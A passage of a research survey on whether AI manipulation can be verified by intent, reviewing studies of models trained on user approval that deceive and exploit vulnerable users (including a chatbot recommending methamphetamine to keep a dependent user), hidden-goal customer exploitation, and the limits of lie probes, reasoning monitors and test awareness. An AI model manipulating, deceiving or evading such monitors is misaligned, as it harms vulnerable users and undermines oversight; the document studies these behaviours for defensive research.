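To examine the model's reasoning, the researchers asked a version trained with 10 per cent vulnerable users to write private notes before replying, which it had not done in training. One invented user, Pedro, had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier and was afraid that exhaustion would cause him to lose his job. When the researchers described Pedro as dependent on the chatbot, the model wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back, and then recommended a small dose of the drug.

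That looks like a plan, but most of the notes justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Some openly proposed deceiving users for their own good, and a few gave harmful motives without that excuse. The model said recommending drug use was never excusable when asked about it in general terms. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", meaning that reinforcement learning rewards a behaviour and the model then produces reasons for it. Milder prompts produced vague answers, so they had to use an extreme one that repeatedly pressed the model for the root of its motivation. They also warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its reply, so they do not treat the notes as proof of intent.

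### Sales, votes and engagement

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each text. The first training method, rejection fine-tuning, used only the version that the majority preferred. The second, text feedback, also trained the models to predict what each audience member thought of the two versions. The models had instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o then checked the texts for false or misleading claims. The results below are percentages of all texts.

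| Model and problem | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Llama, misrepresentation in sales | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Qwen, disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| Llama, disinformation in elections | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Qwen, disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Llama, disinformation on social media | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

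The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, which reflects an increase from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of Qwen's posts. Llama's posts became more popular and were less often false. The abstract reports a 6.3 per cent gain in sales alongside a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3 per cent gain increased misrepresentation by 5.7 per cent.

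The changes are usually increases, though mostly small ones. In 520 of 925 comparisons, human participants preferred the pitches from the Llama model trained with text feedback.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a commercial chat system in production, also found that models that predict users' thumbs up were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the signal favoured flattery. Two other studies found that biased users can make a model less honest even without deliberately malicious training data. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that even a small proportion of biased users made a model markedly less honest. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that training a model on its own conversations consistently made it less honest when biased users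 had picked the ones they preferred.

But rewarding commercial success doesn't always produce more lying. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduced KnownLieBench, a test in which customer-service models have a business reason to deny customers refunds or other things they are owed. The researchers first checked that each model knew what the customer was owed, so they wouldn't mistake ignorance for lying. None of the 18 models was told to lie. Some rarely did, while others lied in several kinds of business. When the researchers used the test for training, rewarding honesty reduced lying, but no reward that favoured the business increased it by more than chance variation.

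A seller can also learn to adapt to its customers without being rewarded specifically for misleading them. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), a model with 30 billion parameters, trained only on the seller's surplus, learned to find out how much buyers valued different products and to match buyers with products. It earned more for the seller than general-purpose models with over a trillion parameters. Customers may not want a seller to find out what they will pay, but doing so need not involve deception.

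### Adding a goal in the prompt

The experiments above mostly changed models by training. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead changed the goals in a model's instructions. The researchers tested 13 models in 1,000 invented situations, such as emotional support and shopping advice, with GPT-4o playing the user. Another instance of GPT-4o scored each four-turn conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulation strategies, and estimated how well the user had kept an independent judgment.

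Yue and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 further instructions. When instructed to steer the user towards an option, prolong the conversation or increase the user's dependence, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.70 higher on creating dependence and 0.36 higher on emotional blackmail, and its users resisted less. Instructions to be objective and respect the user's autonomy lowered the two scores by 1.41 and 1.03. GPT-5.4's users resisted about equally well under both sets of instructions. Yue and colleagues suggest that stronger alignment training kept GPT-5.4 from turning the added goals into effective pressure.

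These results are weaker evidence of unprompted manipulation than those from the training experiments. Even the standard instructions gave the model a secret performance target (a "hidden KPI") and a list of the user's vulnerabilities, and asked it to plan how to meet the target. Telling a model to increase dependence is close to asking it to manipulate. DeepSeek-V3.2 fabricated less under both sets of added instructions than under the standard ones, by 0.47 and 0.60. Yue and colleagues take this as a sign of spontaneous manipulation, even though the standard instructions already contained a secret target.

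The setup also favoured high scores. The judge was told to count even one extra sympathetic sentence if the model had planned it, and the simulated user was told to waver with a 30 to 60 per cent chance whenever the model hit a weakness. Human and automated scores correlated at only 0.46 after adjustment for differences between raters. Comparing the two models is still informative because both faced the same judge and simulated user.

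### An aim, a habit or an adaptation

An intent-based guarantee depends on what, if anything, these models aim at. A model may represent an aim, such as winning approval, predict how the user will react, and choose its words accordingly. Alternatively, only the training process may select for approval, leaving the model with habits such as encouraging anyone whose notes mention dependence. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) takes this view, arguing that a model's design and training can produce manipulation that the model does not intend. A third possibility is that a model adapts to each listener so well that it passes a behavioural test for intent without representing an aim.

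The note about keeping Pedro coming back is the most direct evidence that a model represented an aim. *The Point of No Return* (2026) offers some support from situations where deception was useful but nobody asked for it, such as selling a defective car. The probability that a model would deceive often stayed steady through long stretches of its written reasoning, then changed abruptly at a particular sentence. The abrupt change resembles a decision, but a sentence can also trigger a habit. KnownLieBench shows that models can state the truth and then deny it when they have a reason to, which rules out ignorance as the explanation but does not identify the aim.

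El and Zou's two training methods allow a rough check of whether the models chose their words by their expected effect. Text feedback taught the models to predict the audience's thoughts, which should have helped a model that chose its words this way. But they found that the two methods had similar effects on harmful behaviour on average, and Qwen misrepresented products slightly less often with text feedback than without it.

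Several findings fit learned habits better than scheming. A model can learn to encourage people who like red without representing why they respond well. But red did predict approval in that experiment, so a model that understood its listeners accurately would also have used it. Training alone could have produced the switch from false confirmations to discouraging bookings, even though the switch looks like a schemer finding another way to the same end. The filter had removed many of the lies from the training data but left in the subtler conversations.

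Some of the new falsehoods did not help the models win over their audiences. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen misrepresented about five more products in every thousand, but the audience preferred its pitches to the original model's only 50.08 per cent of the time. One of El and Zou's models changed a reported death toll from at least 78 to 80, which is unlikely to have won many readers. Similarly, the thumbs-up signal in *CharacterFlywheel* could teach a model to flatter because flattery occurs near the end of conversations, whether or not the flattery causes the approval.

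The best evidence of adaptation comes from the test with identical openings, where the model had to decide how to treat each user based on what they said. The trained seller that asks buyers about their preferences is a more benign example. A large enough collection of habits could produce both results, so they don't show that either model represents an aim. DeepSeek-V3.2's response to new goals is different because the aim is written in the prompt, where a developer can read it.

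I think habits explain most of the results for the small trained models, though the identical-openings test is the hardest for that view to explain. Williams et al. and El and Zou mostly used models with about 8 billion parameters. The conclusion may not hold for a much stronger model, which might represent its listeners and plan around them.

### What a guarantee would certify

If the model represents an aim, a verifier that could find that aim could compare it with a list of forbidden ones. The guarantee would then protect credulous users from any plan that relied on their credulity. But the verifier could not simply trust the model's written reasons. In most of its notes in the therapy experiment, the model claimed to be helping the user, so a verifier that trusted those notes and only forbade aiming to leave people worse off would have passed a model that recommended methamphetamine.

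If a model has only habits, a guarantee that it doesn't intend to manipulate is true but worthless, because harmful encouragement hurts users even when it is unintended. A developer could instead certify that training creates no incentive to influence people. Training on users' approval fails that check, since the model's replies affect its reward through users' reactions.

If the model adapts without a stored aim, the guarantee has to rest on its behaviour, and it covers only listeners similar to those tested. Suppose 2 per cent of users are vulnerable and a tester picks 100 users at random. The chance that none of them is vulnerable is 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent. A tester who chooses the sample deliberately will include gullible people, but may not think to include people who like red. The tester has to find the listeners the model has learned in training to treat differently, but no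 longer has to cover every conceivable listener.

### Acting as if it had an incentive

Carroll and Chan's team proposed a definition that doesn't require choosing between these explanations. They call a system manipulative when it acts as if it were deliberately and secretly pursuing an incentive to change people. The chatbot that confirms a failed booking meets this definition whether it has an aim or only a habit, because the lie wins approval and the user cannot see the error. The therapy chatbot probably meets it too, because users can see its encouragement but don't know that it gives other people different advice.

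The definition excludes habits that don't serve the incentive. Qwen's additional misrepresentations barely affected its success with the audience, so it is hard to describe them as a way of pursuing sales. It seems right to call them errors, but a buyer who relies on one is still misled.

Ward and colleagues object that "as if" is imprecise. Their Definition 13 could make it precise. Under that definition, a system acts as if it intends an outcome when some utility function and some model of the world would make its behaviour optimal and the outcome intended. But if the definition allows any model of the listener, even stating a plain fact can count as an attempt to mislead, as it did under guarantees covering every possible belief.

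The definition therefore needs a specific reward and a specific account of how listeners respond. Both were available in these experiments because the researchers chose the reward and simulated the users. The developer of a real chatbot knows the reward but must estimate the responses, including those of small vulnerable groups. A developer who trained the chatbot on user feedback has a record of how users responded, and can search it for the patterns that training exploited.

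## Tests of what a system aims at

A developer's training record shows which behaviour was rewarded, but not what the finished system aims at. Under Definition 13, a system's aims depend on its utility function and its model of the world, which nobody can read directly from a language model. A verifier therefore has to infer the system's aims from its behaviour, conversations or internal computations.

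### Fixing the outcome in advance

Ward and colleagues offer a test that uses only behaviour. The tester picks an outcome that the system may be trying to cause, arranges for it to happen whatever the system does, and checks whether the system then acts differently.

The formal version is their Definition 20. Let Γ be a rule that gives the policy the system would follow in each version of its environment. If M is the environment as it stands and the system follows π in it, the system behaviourally intends the outcomes of O in setting e when

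Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y as under π in W)

for some set of variables Y that contains O and some collection W of settings, with e among the settings chosen for every variable in O. As in Definition 13, no smaller choice of Y or W may have the same result. Utility does not appear in the definition, so the tester need not know the system's goals.

Theorem 21 gives two conditions under which Definitions 20 and 13 always agree. The system must be robustly optimal, meaning that it maximizes expected utility in the original environment and in every altered version of it. It must also keep to π only when π earns strictly more than the alternative. The recommender that shows addictive content illustrates why the second condition is needed. Once the user is certain to watch, every policy earns 1, so the recommender could keep showing addictive content and lose nothing. The tester would then see no change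 and miss the intention.

The test gives the right answer for the online shop's assistant that sent everyone the false warning. If the tester makes credulous buyers feel hurried whatever the assistant sends, plain facts sell more than the warning, and the assistant switches to plain facts. If the tester does this to sceptical buyers instead, the assistant keeps sending the warning. The tester can conclude that the assistant aimed to hurry only the credulous buyers, without knowing the assistant's estimate of how many there were.

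Real systems are rarely optimal in this sense. Ward and colleagues accept that Definition 20 may attribute intent to a very broad range of adaptive systems, and think it suits a system better the more that system resembles a rational agent. They apply it to agents that other researchers trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still went to the end of the level, so the coin was not its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

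Even this check is incomplete, because the definition requires a search through every minimal set of outcomes that includes getting the coin. Ward and colleagues call this search infeasible. With ten outcomes and ten settings, there are 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30.

The test also provides little information about a model that has only learned habits. A therapy chatbot that encourages every user whose notes mention dependence would probably do so even if the user were certain to return. The tester would correctly report that the chatbot did not intend to bring the user back, but that finding would not help the user.

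### The GPT-4 demonstrations

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They used a few prompts and counted a reply as changed if its meaning was different.

In the first demonstration, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call the emergency number and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, GPT-4 recommended an aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek medical help.

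In the second, the instructions told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". Asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It agreed if the user had already suggested a banana, but kept hinting if the user had suggested an apple. By Definition 20, it intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple". In another version, the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and GPT-4 first steered the user towards "monkey", so the test also detects what a system intends as a means to its goal.

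The third demonstration is harder to interpret. A user asked for an English translation of French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and GPT-4 supplied it. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", GPT-4 refused. Applied naively, Definition 20 implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach the user to make C-4, since it refused once the user already knew how. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it didn't intend to teach anyone to make it. Or it may have recognized them from the start, and the explicit mention may have led it to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. In that case, they say, the teaching may have been intentional.

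The same weakness affects the heart-attack case. In the definition, fixing an outcome changes nothing else, but these demonstrations fixed outcomes by adding a sentence that also carries other information. For example, a user with an ambulance on the way has already spoken to someone about the emergency, and a buyer who tells a sales assistant "I'm in a hurry anyway" has revealed an interest in buying. A tester can reduce this problem with control sentences that add similar information without fixing the outcome, as with the apple in the breakfast conversation.

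### Listeners outside the test

A guarantee that a system never intends to mislead anyone has to hold for every listener it might meet, because its reasons may differ between listeners. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to treat users differently according to their favourite colour. A tester whose simulated users never mentioned red would have seen nothing suspicious, and so would have had no outcome to hold fixed. Anyone who tests a system against Definition 13 therefore still has to consider the worst case, which the definition seemed to avoid.

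Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that an observer can infer little about how a system will behave in untested conditions. Their observer sees the system's decisions and the results in one environment, and is allowed to assume that the system understands the effects of its decisions there and maximizes its utility. In their example, a medical system chooses between treatments A and B. The observer has complete data on how patients with high and low blood pressure readings fare under each treatment.

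Two models of the patients fit these data equally well. Suppose another drug sets everyone's blood pressure to the same value. Under one model, treatment A then works for 20 per cent of patients and B for 80 per cent. Under the other, A works for 80 per cent and B for 40 per cent. The observer can't tell which model the system uses, and so can't tell which treatment it would choose.

Their Theorem 1 states when an observer can rule a decision out. Applied to conversation, suppose that some crisis makes every listener frightened, and that the system knows nothing else about them. The theorem then reduces to a simple condition. The observer can rule out a message m* only if, for some other message m,

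p × (a − b) > 1 − p,

where p is the share of frightened listeners in the original data, and a and b are the system's average utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, from sending m and m* to them. Since a − b is at most 1, more than half the original listeners must have been frightened. If only 2 per cent were, no result could rule out any message.

The condition is so strict because people frightened by a crisis may respond differently from people who were already frightened. It is easier to meet if the observer has data from several environments or knows something about why people are frightened. A tester can also simulate the crisis and watch what the system does, but this works only for changes the tester has thought of. By Theorem 3, if the system has information showing that its listeners have changed and the observer has no idea how they changed, the observer can't rule out anything.

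Bellot and colleagues also prove a limit on inferring intent. By their definition, a system "intends" to be fair if, in its own model, changing a person's group would make no difference to its expected utility. Their Theorem 5 implies that any behaviour is compatible with such a model, so an observer can never conclude that the system intends to be unfair. The same mathematics applies if the group is credulous buyers, so someone who only watches a seller cannot establish that a buyer's credulity makes a difference in the seller's own model. Experiments that vary credulity can provide better evidence, which is a reason to prefer Ward and colleagues' test to passive monitoring.

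### Recovering the system's listener model

A verifier who knew how the system expected people to respond could apply Definition 13 directly. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently capable agent's behaviour reveals a model of its environment.

In the proof, the agent is offered a choice of goals. Suppose a tester wants to know how likely a pushy message is to make a calm listener feel hurried. The tester asks the agent to achieve either of two results over 100 such messages: at most 20 listeners feel hurried, or more than 20 do. The agent's first action commits it to one result, and a competent agent picks the more likely one. The tester then repeats the request with 21, 22 and so on. If the true probability is 0.3, the agent will switch from "more than" to "at most" at around 30, and the tester can infer the probability from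 that number.

Let P be the true probability of some change in the environment, n the greatest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ its maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For an agent that performs optimally on goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most 0.07 for P = 0.5 and at most 0.02 for P = 0.02. In the second case, the error can be as large as the probability itself. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent of limited ability need not learn rare transitions. A reaction that only a few vulnerable users have is a rare transition if the system can't identify those users in advance.

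The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and fixed probabilities, in which the agent sees everything and can get from any state to any other. A listener fits none of these assumptions well. Someone who has caught a seller lying does not easily go back to trusting it, and nobody can see what a listener thinks. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes 2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments and to agents that sometimes act at random, but it still states the agent's goals in terms of the hidden states. If the goals mention only what the agent can observe, the agent need not model the underlying world. A seller trained on sales has goals of that kind, so it may predict purchases very well without any model of buyers' beliefs.

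Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, its behaviour puts no limits on the probabilities in its model. The agent's choice between two messages shows which it expects to sell better, but not how well it expects either to sell. When developers use short-sighted training to remove incentives, they therefore also remove the behaviour a tester would need to recover the system's model.

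Intent depends on what the system believes, whereas the theorem recovers what is true. The difference is small for a competent agent, whose model must be roughly accurate, but an assistant that wrongly thinks its customers are gullible is not competent in this sense. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers an agent's own model if the tester assumes instead that the agent performs well as judged by its own beliefs. They also caution that the theorem proves only that a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. A recovered listener model might therefore have played no part in the choice of message.

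In the experiment, the procedure recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, which is better than the theorem guarantees. But the environment was random and had only 20 states and five actions, so it was far simpler than a conversation.

### Exploitation in customer conversations

An outside auditor often has only conversations to examine. Jiang, Li and colleagues (*The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, 2026) measured how much an auditor could learn from them. In one of their invented scenarios, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. With no instructions about which to recommend, the model recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When the airline gave it hidden instructions to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher, "considering how tight things are right now".

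Jiang and colleagues ran 540 such scenarios with 15 models and collected 619,600 replies. They first recorded which of two options a model preferred and dropped scenarios where it had no clear preference. They then made the option it had not preferred the operator's goal. Each customer either disclosed a weakness (distress, lack of money, lack of knowledge or having nobody to ask) or stated the opposite, for example that money was no problem. Two other language models labelled the replies. A reply counted as exploitative if it used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to take the operator's option, decide at once or stop asking others.

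The researchers measured targeting as the increase in exploitation that the operator's goal caused among customers with a weakness, minus the increase among matched controls. This comes close to a test of aims, since it varies both the goal and the listener. Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the operator's goal, and 12 used customers' distress or lack of money to do so. In the nine open-source models with a plainly stated goal, the goal raised exploitation by 6.7 percentage points more for distressed customers than for calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for those with enough. Customers who said they knew little fared slightly better than those who claimed to understand the subject. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1 per cent of replies.

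The researchers then trained classifiers to separate exploitative replies from ordinary sales talk. The better of the two main classifiers was right 79 per cent of the time when given only the reply and 83 per cent when also given the customer's message, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Language models that judged without such training averaged at most 62 per cent. A separate task was to decide whether a push came from an operator's goal or from the model itself. The table gives results as AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would again give 50 per cent.

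| Replies tested | Detecting exploitation | Detecting an operator's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source models, goal stated plainly | 88.6 | 94.9 |
| Open-source models, told to hide the goal | 89.4 | 61.2 |
| GPT and Gemini models, goal stated plainly | 91.7 | 93.7 |
| GPT and Gemini models, told to hide the goal | 90.1 | 53.3 |

Telling a model to hide its goal made the goal very hard to detect but left the exploitation as visible as before. An auditor could therefore enforce a rule against exploiting customers' weaknesses more easily than one that depends on where the aim came from. Training the classifiers on several styles of instruction, including hidden goals, raised the last figure in the table from 53.3 to 84.3, but styles missing from the training data remained harder to classify.

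Here too, classifiers did worse on unfamiliar listeners. Those trained on three of the weaknesses and tested on the fourth had an AUROC of 73 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for those trained on the same number of replies covering all four. The classifiers also missed more exploitation of customers with a weakness than of the controls. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because sympathetic and exploitative replies share many words. They studied single replies and did not measure whether customers would follow the advice.

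### Whether results carry over

A developer can't test every situation, so it matters whether good behaviour in one predicts good behaviour in another. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six models in 13,590 scenarios across six environments: bargaining, debate, a village that shares a common fund, sales, a selection committee and an email inbox. They defined manipulation by what the models did and made no claims about intentions.

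In each of the first five environments, the models were ranked by how much they manipulated when their instructions permitted it. The average rank correlation between environments was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The most manipulative model in debates was the least manipulative in sales.

This is a reason not to certify a model based on one environment, but the figure is weaker evidence than it looks. With six models, a single correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and none exceeded 0.55 or fell below −0.60. The environments also measured different things, so a model could be persuasive in debates and honest about products. The debate score was how far a model moved the jurors, which depends on skill, while the sales score was the share of false or misleading answers.

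Some patterns did carry over. In the first five environments, instructions and real penalties mattered most when models could misrepresent what they would do, and the difficulty of succeeding honestly mattered most when they could misrepresent facts. Because the model handling the inbox had a hidden instruction to bury certain messages, Zaman and colleagues predicted that the inbox would fit the first pattern, and it did. A tester could use such patterns to choose which conditions to vary, but they would not show how an individual model behaves. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, buried about a fifth of the relevant messages even when told that the topic should make no difference, while the other models mostly complied.

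### Probes for lies

Researchers with access to a model can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognize some property from these activations, such as whether the model is lying.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest success so far, using probes trained on 163,016 labelled transcripts. In one test, two models deny having the same hidden goal, but the researchers trained only one of them to have it. With the models' reasoning removed, nobody could tell the lie from the honest denial by reading them. In the best result on hidden goals, the probe separated true from false cases with an AUROC of 99.7 per cent. Earlier probes had failed in a similar setting.

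The probe detects knowing falsehoods, meaning statements the model believes to be false. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose this target to avoid philosophical disputes about deception, and they explicitly do not try to detect deceptive intent or misleading truths. Their probe might catch the shop's false warning about stock, but it is not designed to catch the adviser who misled the saver with accurate figures. It also would not help with a seller that arranges true statements in whatever order best exploits the buyer.

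To label their data, the researchers still needed criteria for what a model believes. One of these resembles Definition 20. If a model denies something under pressure but affirms it when they remove the pressure and change as little else as possible, they conclude that the model believed it all along.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) goes further and concludes that probes detect intent and not merely particular content. The researchers trained the probes on a model told to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then tested them on ten other datasets of deceptive conversations. "Intent" here may mean little more than playing a deceptive role. A system that learned to mislead people because doing so improved sales during training has had no such instruction. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that all the existing benchmarks used system-prompt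 instructions to produce deception, and that probes with near-perfect scores on them failed when the kind of data changed.

A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many cases when false alarms are kept rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe for falsification by AI agents. The probe caught 56.8 per cent of cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, and 18.9 per cent when it allowed them on 1 per cent. If 100 conversations in 10,000 contained a falsification and each of the others had one neutral turn, the looser threshold would catch 57 of the 100 and raise 198 false alarms, while the stricter one would catch 19 and raise 99. The agents were Gemini models, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed their transcripts. The probe therefore found signs of falsification in the transcripts and could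 not have detected the Gemini models' aims.

Testing a detector of intent requires examples in which the intent is already known. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that labelling such examples requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals, and that for current models there may be no fact that settles those claims. Researchers can avoid this by training a goal into a model, as in the hidden-goal test, but they then have to assume that goals which arise by accident look similar inside the model. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) adds that a probe designed to detect inner conflict can miss a system that represents its harmful conduct as right.

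### Written reasoning and test awareness

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can search it for plans to mislead. As with the therapy chatbot's well-meaning notes, the monitor can miss harm that a model presents as help. Models can also leave their real reasons out. Haralambiev cites Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models often failed to mention information that had influenced their answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues call reliance on written reasoning fragile, because training has accidentally put pressure on frontier models' written reasoning in numerous incidents and because models are becoming more capable without it. Finding an openly described plan to exploit someone is therefore good evidence of that aim, but finding no such plan is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

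All of these methods work less well if the system behaves differently under test. Some models can tell when they are being tested, and Haralambiev cites work by Nguyen and colleagues (2025) in which probes detected this awareness. Zaman and colleagues did not measure it, and note that the same limitation applies to all evaluations of manipulation in language models. In Ward and colleagues' test, such awareness can cause errors in both directions. A system that recognizes the test may send only plain facts, leaving the tester nothing to investigate. Or an odd added sentence may alert the system to the test, and if it changes its reply for that reason, the tester would mistake the change for evidence of intent.

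### Compared with checking a listener model

Developers who preferred an effect-based guarantee would have to verify a model of how people respond, which is difficult in other ways. A tester can run one system repeatedly from the same starting point, changing a single sentence each time, but cannot do this with a person. If 1,000 random trials turn up no manipulation, the true rate could still be 0.3 per cent, because at that rate about one set of 1,000 trials in 20 would contain no cases. A million trials with no manipulation would lower this limit to 0.0003 per cent. Jiang and colleagues' 619,600 replies show that testing on nearly this scale is practical with models, whereas a study with a million human participants would be very expensive.

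In a test of aims, simulated listeners only have to be convincing enough for the system to treat them as real, even if they don't respond as real people would. This is why it matters so much whether the system detects that it is being tested. A study of effects, by contrast, needs real people or an accurate substitute.

Results are easier to verify in studies of effects than in studies of aims. A researcher can ask a customer whether a product is about to sell out and compare the answer with the stock. Researchers cannot check in a similar way whether the seller wanted the customer to believe the product was about to sell out, unless they gave the seller that goal themselves.

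A listener model has to be right about everyone who responds unusually, including people who seem ordinary until they panic. A test of aims has to cover every difference between listeners that the system can detect, but it can ignore the rest because the system can't adjust its plans to them.

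## Harm to vulnerable users, measured by effect

A system can aim at something harmful and fail, or do harm without aiming at it. A rule against certain aims would protect almost everyone if both were rare, but experiments with people show that aims and effects often differ. The worst harm that journalists have linked to real chatbots may have occurred without any harmful aim.

### Tactics and their success

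In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Canfer Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or compared two invented food supplements. They stated their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the subject. They could then act on that view, for example by giving up part of their bonus to support a campaign they believed was real.

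About a third of the participants learned from cards whose arguments favoured one side. The rest talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. It was also instructed to use manipulative tactics with half of these people, and not to deceive anyone or invent facts with the other half.

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity and efficacy. Propensity is the share of the model's replies that contain at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency, and pressure to conform. A language model counted the tactics, but only in the public policy conversations. Efficacy is how much more likely people were to change their views or act on them after talking to the model than after reading the cards.

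The model used manipulative tactics in 30.3 per cent of replies when instructed to and in 8.8 per cent when not. Yet on public policy, the researchers found no significant difference in efficacy between the two versions, both of which were more persuasive than the cards. In finance, the manipulative instructions led more people to strengthen their existing views, but did not significantly change how many reversed their views or invested their bonus. In health, the instructions led more people to reverse their views. Without those instructions, the model strengthened people's views less often than the cards did.

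Results also varied by tactic. People changed their minds less often in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more often when the model disparaged some other group. These are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt when someone was already resisting.

Both versions of the model had the same kind of hidden goal, so by Definition 13 both intended to change people's views. The study therefore distinguishes a system's effects from its methods more than from its aims. A developer who forbade the eight tactics would have made the model behave much better, but might not have made it much less persuasive.

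The study also shows that a listener model based on one country can be a poor guide to how people respond in another. Of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference in how people responded. A developer who had measured effects only in Britain would have had a poor basis for a guarantee in India.

### Advisers with a hidden objective

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour and colleagues (2025) found that an AI adviser's aims mattered a great deal. They asked 233 people to make financial and emotional decisions, such as what to buy or how to settle a conflict, with help from an AI adviser. One adviser tried only to benefit the user. Another secretly aimed to steer the user towards a worse option, and a third had the same kind of aim plus a set of established psychological tactics.

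The researchers compared how often people rated the option the adviser was secretly promoting above the best one. In financial decisions, the hidden objective multiplied the odds of this mistake by 5.24, or by 7.96 when the adviser also had the tactics. The figures for emotional decisions were 5.52 and 5.71. If one in five people had made the mistake with the neutral adviser, odds ratios of 5.24 and 7.96 would raise that share to 57 and 67 per cent.

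Overall, the tactics made no clear difference. Participants rated options in hypothetical situations with little at stake, so the results don't show how many people would lose real money. But they suggest that a tester learns more from finding a hidden objective than from counting tactics. Jiang and colleagues note that participants still rated the manipulative advisers as helpful, so a developer who relied on user ratings would have missed the problem.

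*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar contrast in politics. Models instructed to argue for a side clearly persuaded people. Without that instruction, they had no detectable effect on people's positions, even though they had measurable political leanings.

### Covert and open argument

A hidden aim does not always have a large effect, however. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, without telling them so. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third did the same but then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

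The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

An aim-based rule, such as a ban on secretly trying to change people's minds, forbids the eight weeks of covert chatbot argument and allows the open conversation. An effect-based rule, such as a ban on any system shifting opinion by more than 5 points, does the reverse. The aim-based rule seems closer to what people mean by manipulation. Someone who hears an argument, knows its purpose and finds it convincing has not obviously been harmed, however far their opinion moves. But if the open arguments were misleading, the effect-based rule would be a better guide to the damage.

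Openness was probably not the reason the open conversation worked better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective. Some of them used an interface that named the model's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the model's objective than other participants' did.

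A likelier explanation is that the open conversation contained much more argument. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, mainly because they supplied more information more quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. A chatbot that has to wait for someone to bring up an economic policy has few chances to supply information about it.

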